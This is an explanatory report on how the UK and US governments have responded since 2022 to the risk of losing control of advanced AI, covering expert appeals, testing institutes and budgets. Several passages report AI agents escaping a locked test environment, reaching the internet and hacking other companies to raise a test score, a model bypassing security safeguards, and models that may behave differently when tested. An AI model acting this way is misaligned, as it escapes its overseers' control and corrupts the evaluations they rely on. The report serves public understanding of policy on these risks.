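# Government responses to the risk of losing control of advanced AI: the UK and the US since 2022

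## The risk of losing control, and where the two governments started in 2022

Loss of control means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Researchers have warned of this for many years, and some of the companies that build the systems have recently done so too. In 2022, neither the United Kingdom nor the United States had a law on the most capable AI systems or an official body that tested them for dangerous abilities. As of December 2026, the UK has a well-regarded testing institute but still no such law. In the US, some states have passed laws, but Congress has not.

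### Frontier models, loss of control and recursive self-improvement

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and it is general-purpose if the same program can do varied tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract or planning an experiment. Frontier models improve quickly. In 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* listed making apps, scoring highly on school exams and summarising long documents among their abilities. In October 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the model proposed a design, received feedback from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no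 human input between rounds.

Lawmakers need a more stable definition than "the best at the moment", so they often use the amount of computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's 2025 law both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The main advantage of this measure is that a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough proxy. In a 2023 assessment, the UK government argued that risk depends on what a model can do and how people use it. It also argued that a frontier model could be dangerous without being an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.

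Loss of control differs from both misuse and bias. In misuse, a person uses AI for a harmful aim. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* gives the example of criminals who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. Those criminals were in control of the AI. In bias, a system that scores loan or job applications treats some groups unfairly, often because its training data did, and its owner can correct or withdraw it once the pattern is discovered. When control is lost, no person is directing the system and no owner can simply withdraw it, so police work, access restrictions and discrimination law offer little help.

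Two events from the autumn of 2026 show the difference between misuse and loss of control. In November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, though the Associated Press (2026) reported that the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. If Burnham is right, that was misuse. Business Standard reports that an internal model at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that in September the company paused most training and evaluation of its most capable models. That was a limited failure of control, since OpenAI could still stop the work. The categories can overlap, since an attacker might deliberately release a system that nobody could then stop.

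Recursive self-improvement is the route to loss of control that most worries British officials at the end of 2026. In this process, AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each model does the research that produces a better one, so progress no longer depends on how fast human researchers work. Changes that used to take years might then take far less time.

The loop can cause trouble even when it is incomplete, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explained in a letter summarised by Inc. Russia (2026). If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and an error they miss can carry over into later generations of models. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology,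 a non-profit organisation, examines where ordinary automation ends and the recursive kind begins.

### From a long-term risk to a near one

For years officials treated loss of control as a long-term risk. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, ministers promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned" refers to a system whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Ministers contrasted this risk with those "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Calling it long-term made sense at the time, because the danger depended on abilities that no existing system had, and nobody could say when one would.

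Official opinion then shifted unevenly. In May 2023 Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook and a critic of the government's approach, claimed that the Foreign Office had consulted widely and judged loss of control a plausible outcome of extremely high significance, but that ministers still favoured a light touch (The Independent, *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*). The government's published position later that year was more guarded. It said that it lacked the evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and that many experts thought one highly unlikely. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said that his staff had begun to examine "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, but added that he was not forecasting film plots (The Independent,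 *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025).

The sharpest change came with the AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. The institute's leaders believed, though they "remain[ed] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham spoke of a tipping point the next day.

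What had changed was mostly the evidence on how much AI research AI now does. Inc. Russia lists the main figures:

- At Anthropic, Claude models did the bulk of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.
- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

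AISI's own test results are consistent with this. The length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

None of these figures measures loss of control, and none records a model that built its successor alone. The case that the risk is near is an extrapolation, and AISI treated it as one. Shortages of computing power or fresh training data could slow progress, as could the models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the statistics are also the developers' own estimates. But companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before any release, so officials' information may lag behind what the models can do. The risk seems closer than ministers assumed in 2021, though nobody can say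 with confidence how much closer.

### What policy existed in 2022

The British strategy of 2021 had one short passage on long-term risk. In it, the government promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and said that the Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety. The government deferred the decision on whether the UK needed new rules to a White Paper (a formal statement of policy, often a step towards a law).

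The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave an interim answer in July 2022 in *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). It acknowledged that no UK law had been "explicitly written to regulate AI", though older laws, such as those on data protection and equality, covered parts of it. The department saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but did not rule it out. Existing regulators would each apply six non-statutory principles in their own sectors: safe use, technical security, transparency, fairness, a legal person answerable for each system, and a way to contest decisions. They were to focus on real, identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones.

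The argument for this approach was reasonable. The same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, a medicines or financial regulator knows its field better than a central office would, and a fixed list of risks soon becomes outdated. The department was also writing four months before ChatGPT's release, with fairly modest systems in mind. Its examples of large language models were GPT-3, Chinchilla and LaMDA, and it associated such models with privacy problems, offensive output and inherited bias.

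However, the design left a gap in how loss of control would be regulated. The department wanted to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. A general-purpose model in training has no use yet and belongs to no sector, so no particular regulator would have been responsible for a danger that arose inside the developer's laboratory. The department did observe that AI can make decisions "without express intent or the ongoing control of a human", but it concluded from this that some person or company must be legally liable for the result.

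The American starting point was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint focused on automated decisions about credit, housing, work and medical care. It recommended testing before deployment but did not treat the loss of human control over an AI system as a distinct problem.

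In 2022, neither government could have checked a frontier model for itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested face-recognition software for years, but no agency examined general-purpose models for dangerous abilities before release. The UK founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued for a public body partly on the grounds that some tests require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only governments hold. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to do anything. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, also began as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June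 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

### How the two countries make rules

In the UK, the party or coalition with a majority in the House of Commons normally forms the government, so a bill that ministers really want usually passes if they introduce it. The government sets out its plans in the King's Speech, which it writes and the monarch reads at the opening of each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. A bill promised there must still pass both Houses, and some are never introduced. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer words. More than a year later, a supporter of the pledge complained in a LabourList opinion article, *AI superintelligence regulation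 is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), that no bill had followed.

Select committees are the main place where Parliament examines policy between bills. Each is a cross-party group of members, and most committees examine the work of one government department. A committee calls witnesses, takes written evidence and publishes recommendations. The government is expected to reply within about two months, but the committee cannot make it act on the recommendations. The Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, questions the prime minister in person. Burnham gave his November 2026 warning to this committee.

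An American president does not have the same control over the legislature. The president's party may not control Congress, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past opponents. Presidents therefore rely heavily on executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An order is quick to issue, but it can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to make developers report on their largest models.

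The states also pass their own laws. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call both of these preemption. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, so until Congress legislates, the states are largely free to regulate AI. California matters more than most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

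The dates below show how often each country has changed direction.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | UK | Ministers propose principles for existing regulators and no new law |
| October 2022 | US | The White House publishes the non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests |
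| November 2023 | UK | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit |
| July 2024 | UK | The new Labour government promises legislation on the most powerful models |
| September 2024 | US | California's governor vetoes a safety bill for large models |
| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office |
| February 2025 | UK | Kyle renames AISI, replacing "Safety" with "Security" |
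| September 2025 | US | California's governor signs a narrower law on frontier developers |
| December 2025 | US | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws; New York's governor signs one days later |
| September 2026 | US | Trump writes that a "strong and smart" president is the only guardrail AI needs |
| November 2026 | UK | Burnham warns of a tipping point and seeks a G20 agreement on human control |

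## What experts have urged governments to do

Since March 2023, researchers, public figures and company staff have made repeated appeals about advanced AI. Nearly everyone who made specific proposals wants outsiders to test frontier models, companies to disclose risks and developers to report serious incidents. They disagree about whether governments should license models, pause their development or ban the most powerful kind. Burnham's proposals of November 2026 are similar to the widely supported measures. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: human control over AI systems, transparency and incident reporting by developers, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and benefits for the public.

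### The appeals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also called for new regulators, official tracking of very large computing facilities, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. These requests received much less attention than the pause, but most of them reappear in later appeals.

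The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) said that pranksters had added some false names before the launch, and that it had since checked the most prominent names. Six months later, the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No leading laboratory paused, and neither the British nor the American government ordered a pause.

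The letter's signatories did not explain how anyone could check that a laboratory had stopped, and they were vague about what researchers would achieve in six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still makes the second criticism, although he now wants AI development to slow down too. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

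Two months after the pause letter, many of those who had refused to sign it did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing the danger of AI wiping out humanity should be a global priority, along with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but not Meta's leaders. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action on the scale of past cooperation over nuclear war.

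The statement contained no policy, which made it easy to sign. It gave ministers a reason to take the subject seriously but no guidance on what to do. It is good evidence that company leaders acknowledged an extreme risk in 2023, but little evidence of which rules they would have accepted.

A survey from the same month was more specific. Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, sent *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) to 92 experts in AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The questionnaire had 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build AGI should do, and respondents rated how far they agreed with each. On average they agreed with all 50. For five practices, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly:

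- assessing risks before deployment
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- having third parties audit models
- restricting unsafe uses
- red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave

These results do not quite show an expert consensus on regulation, although they are often cited as evidence of one. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, and someone can favour an audit while opposing a law that requires one. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and people who work on AI safety are probably more worried than AI researchers in general. The survey is now more than three years old. It does show that outside testing and auditing were already mainstream ideas among specialists before either government had a testing institute.

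### From warnings to specific demands, 2024 and 2025

The most detailed programme, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton wrote it with 23 co-authors, including Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several prominent Chinese scholars, but no head of a frontier AI company. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to create expert institutions that could act quickly, require developers to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and give outside evaluators access to advanced systems before deployment.

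Bengio and colleagues' most consequential proposal was to shift the burden of proof from regulators to developers. Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous. Under the proposal, developers of the riskiest systems would have to show that their plans kept the risk acceptably low, as nuclear plant builders and drug makers do. They said governments should also be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models, restrict how autonomous those models are, require security strong enough to resist state hackers, and halt work when worrying abilities appear. Governments could write many of these rules in advance and apply them only if models reached certain capabilities, so they would not have to decide now how dangerous AI will become.

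The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the annual meeting of world leaders at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with robust enforcement. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The two companies' chief executives were not among the initial signatories. The organisers gave examples of possible limits, such as bans on giving AI command of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the final list to governments. Experts can support red lines in general much more easily than agree on where each one lies. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and the agreement Burnham wants would come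 at a summit in late November 2027.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which went further than its pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 signatures and described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. They included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

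Such a ban needs a test that officials can apply before the system exists, and the signatories did not provide one. They also did not say who would judge the scientific consensus or how to measure public support. The statement is best read as a claim about who should carry the burden of proof, and it is much stronger than the similar claim in *Science*.

### The industry's own appeals, 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal signed by employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It did not ask the government to slow development yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes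 it as a request for the means to do so if that ever becomes necessary.

The signatories were unusually close to AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 names the day after publication and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The total was 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

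The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even Altman, a leading advocate of faster progress, who then said that developers might have to pace their work so that society could adapt. Company staff turned to the government because of the "prisoner's dilemma" in the headline. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down.

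In September Amodei set out a plan in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China. He committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. The second step is difficult under competition law, because rivals that agree to restrict their output can look like a cartel. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he therefore suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety.

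Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to contribute substantially to building its successors, and the July attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers make models more reliable, study their inner workings and improve the tests. The botnet forecast is his own guess, but the July attack did happen, and there had been no comparable event when the pause letter was published in 2023.

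On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and the hostile but detailed opinion column in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise its five principles:

1. Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
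2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for national security risks, including loss of control. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, much as some banks host their supervisors.
4. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
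5. An agency would set capability thresholds and matching safety standards, and would block models that crossed a threshold without meeting the standard.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. It would slow recursive self-improvement and give human researchers time to study a model before it influenced its successor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own models. The difference between 14 days and 90 suggests how long a company will wait while its competitors remain free to continue.

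Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a future model might do, so approving models case by case could mean approving dangerous work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. According to Common Dreams, he said that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would have let officials block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Hot Air objected that the law would bind American companies while Chinese ones continued, and that many of the likely auditors have close ties to Anthropic.

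Bullock's point seems the strongest, because it concerns something Anthropic has done and Anthropic can answer it by backing a stricter bill. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that his rivals would struggle to meet, and Anthropic had floated on the stock market eleven days before his essay appeared. But the proposed rules would also restrict Anthropic, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as conceding that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

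### What nearly all of them ask for, and what divides them

Testing, disclosure and incident reporting are popular partly because they commit a government to little. They appeal both to people who expect a catastrophe and want early warning, and to people who think the danger is exaggerated and want evidence to settle the matter. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international expert panel led by Bengio, says officials face a dilemma, because they may act too late if they wait for firm evidence and may impose useless rules if they do not. Collecting information is a sensible response to both risks.

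People who agree on the principle can still disagree about the details, such as whether a company should let testers see a finished model for a few days or watch its training for months. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects some companies would learn to write reports that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says companies have so far given embedded evaluators less than the full access they promised. Even with good access, the evidence may be unreliable because powerful models may behave differently when someone is testing them.

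Experts disagree much more about how a government should act on what it learns. One option is licensing, under which a company may not train or release certain models without permission. Supporters say that a penalty after the event comes too late for a system that might escape control. Opponents reply that officials lack the knowledge to decide, and that only large companies can afford the paperwork. Amodei's outline is close to a licence for the most capable models, although he describes it as a power to block.

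The main disagreement about a pause is over rivals. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks AI can be built safely. thezvi notes that the first objection applies to a pause by the United States alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country. If he would, the argument is about diplomacy and verification; otherwise, it is about how likely a disaster is and how much people would lose by waiting for AI's benefits.

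Supporters of a ban go further, because they doubt that extra time would be enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders compares slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Experts disagree about whether there is a cliff and whether the driver can see roughly where it is, and the comparison depends on both. A permanent ban is also stricter than the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which signatories would lift if the two conditions were met.

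### The case for resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view of AI that most of these appeals depend on. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which was transformative but took decades to spread because factories had to reorganise around it. AI models may improve quickly, but hospitals, courts and companies adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to give societies time to adapt.

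They are therefore sceptical of nonproliferation, their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands through licences or limits on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). These policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies, so a single failure can do more damage. The model is also often a poor place for safeguards. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can check the sender, the links and the pattern of messages.

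Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means strengthening society so it can absorb attacks and accidents wherever they come from. This includes better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, research on actual harms and more technical expertise in government. They would also keep open models available so defenders can use them. On loss of control, they argue that a system's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so monitoring, restricted permissions and the ability to switch it off can keep people in charge even when its goals are imperfect.

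Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is strongest on misuse. Criminals and hostile states will eventually get capable models whatever Washington or London does, and better defences help against all of them. The advice is weaker on dangers that arise inside a developer. It relies on AI being adopted slowly, as it is in hospitals and banks, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day. In July, OpenAI's agents also gained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was small and that ordinary security measures would have prevented much of it. But those measures failed at a leading AI company, so it seems risky to rely on them alone.

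Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposes lighter rules in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He would require large developers to publish how they test for severe risks and how they intend their models to behave. People who would ban superintelligence also want compulsory disclosure, but Ball would not regulate development itself. Courts would continue to handle claims for harm under existing common law, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball thinks there is not yet enough agreement about what AI is to justify more.

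### Eight demands

The experts' advice can be summarised as eight demands. The first five have the broadest support, although their advocates differ on how much the law should require. The last three are more contentious because they involve refusing permission, stopping a company's work or making companies pay.

| Demand | What it would require | Who has urged it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testers | Outside experts can examine a model before release and, in newer proposals, before internal use | Bengio and colleagues in *Science*; Amodei |
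| Public money for safety research | Governments fund work on making AI safe and on measuring its risks | The pause letter's signatories; Bengio and colleagues; Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Disclosure | Developers reveal how they assess and limit severe risks | Ball; Amodei; Burnham |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell the authorities or the public about serious failures | Bengio and colleagues; Narayanan and Kapoor; Amodei; Burnham |
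| Independent audit | Someone outside the company checks its safety claims | The pause letter's signatories; most experts in the 2023 survey; Amodei |
| Approval or liability | A company needs permission beforehand, or pays for harm afterwards | Bengio and colleagues, for both; Ball, for liability under existing law |
| Power to halt | Officials can stop a release, a training run or internal use | The pause letter's signatories; Bengio and colleagues; Amodei |
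| International limits | Countries agree on what developers may not build, or how fast they may proceed | The Red Lines signatories; Amodei, for agreed limits on pace |

Approval and liability are in the same row because both give a company a reason to be careful before it releases a model. Neither is a good substitute for the other when the feared harm is loss of control, since a court can award damages only if the harm is limited enough for someone to sue and the company can afford to pay. thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting both regulation and liability, so that a careless company could still owe compensation even if it had followed the rules.

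## How governments test frontier models

Both governments have done more to give testers access to models than to meet any other demand. AISI in the UK and CAISI in the US examine frontier models, often before their public release. But neither can require a company to provide a model for testing or stop it from releasing one.

### From agreement to release

No UK law or US federal law requires developers to hand over their models, so the institutes have to negotiate access with each company before testing. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with CAISI in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their terms to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The five include most of the leading American developers, though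 not Meta.

The developer then lets the testers use the model. *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the American agreements cover testing before and after release, and that developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a refusal to write malicious software, for example, shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

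Testing methods depend on the risk. For biological and chemical risks, testers can check whether a model has expert knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. For hacking, they can let it work as an agent, running commands and using software by itself inside a simulated network. Agents are harder to judge than written answers. Sayash Kapoor, in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight, where testers who check only that it booked the right one may miss a serious mistake along the way. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

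Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, so it can fix weaknesses before launch. Some findings appear in the model's system card, which describes the developer's safety tests. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI's work is useful to developers. It is weaker evidence that CAISI's work is less useful, because some findings may be too sensitive to publish.

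The company decides whether to release the model, whatever the testers find. The US government has other powers that can keep a model off the market, such as export controls, but CAISI is not in charge of them.

### How AISI and CAISI differ

The two institutes began in the same month with almost the same name, and have since grown apart.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
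| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025, and again by October 2026 |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no regulatory powers | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with no regulatory powers |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's number |
| Regular budget | £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review | $10 million a year |
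| Main subjects | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, human control of AI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models |

Both governments dropped the word "Safety" from the names of their AI institutes, for different reasons. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted to make clear that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work would not change. In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. After the name change,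 the US centre continued to test for much the same dangers.

Its latest name, abbreviated CAISSI, reflects Trump's preferred vocabulary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he ordered agencies to stop using "artificial intelligence". The change does not affect how capable a model must be before the centre tests it.

The difference in remit matters more. Kyle said in 2025 that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. CAISI's remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not list loss of control. The word "demonstrable" could exclude it altogether, since the case for taking it seriously rests largely on extrapolation. CAISI must also assess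 foreign models for hidden backdoors and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. That last task may make it awkward for CAISI to publish alarming results about American models.

CAISI has also changed heads repeatedly this year. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In August Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent office, became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

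In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. An official quoted in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* said coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. The supporters may be right about influence, but while the centre's reports stay secret, outsiders have little way of checking whether findings have been altered or suppressed.

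AISI is better connected within government. Transformer notes that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. ITPro reports that Burnham plans to open AISI's expertise to other countries.

### What the two governments spend

The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* confirms that CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year and in each of the previous two. Transformer gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

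AISI's annual budget is less clear. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that it was to receive £240 million in the June 2025 settlement, which set departments' budgets for several years. If that covers four years, it is £60 million a year, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, which matches the Associated Press figure. If it covers three, the annual amount is closer to eleven times CAISI's regular budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one, but includes the loan in the American figure. By any of these estimates, the United States spends far less than the UK on testing frontier models, although most of the leading developers are based there.

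The gap will probably widen. In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the UK government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four AI security items, which add up to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "cyber shield" that will use AI agents for defence

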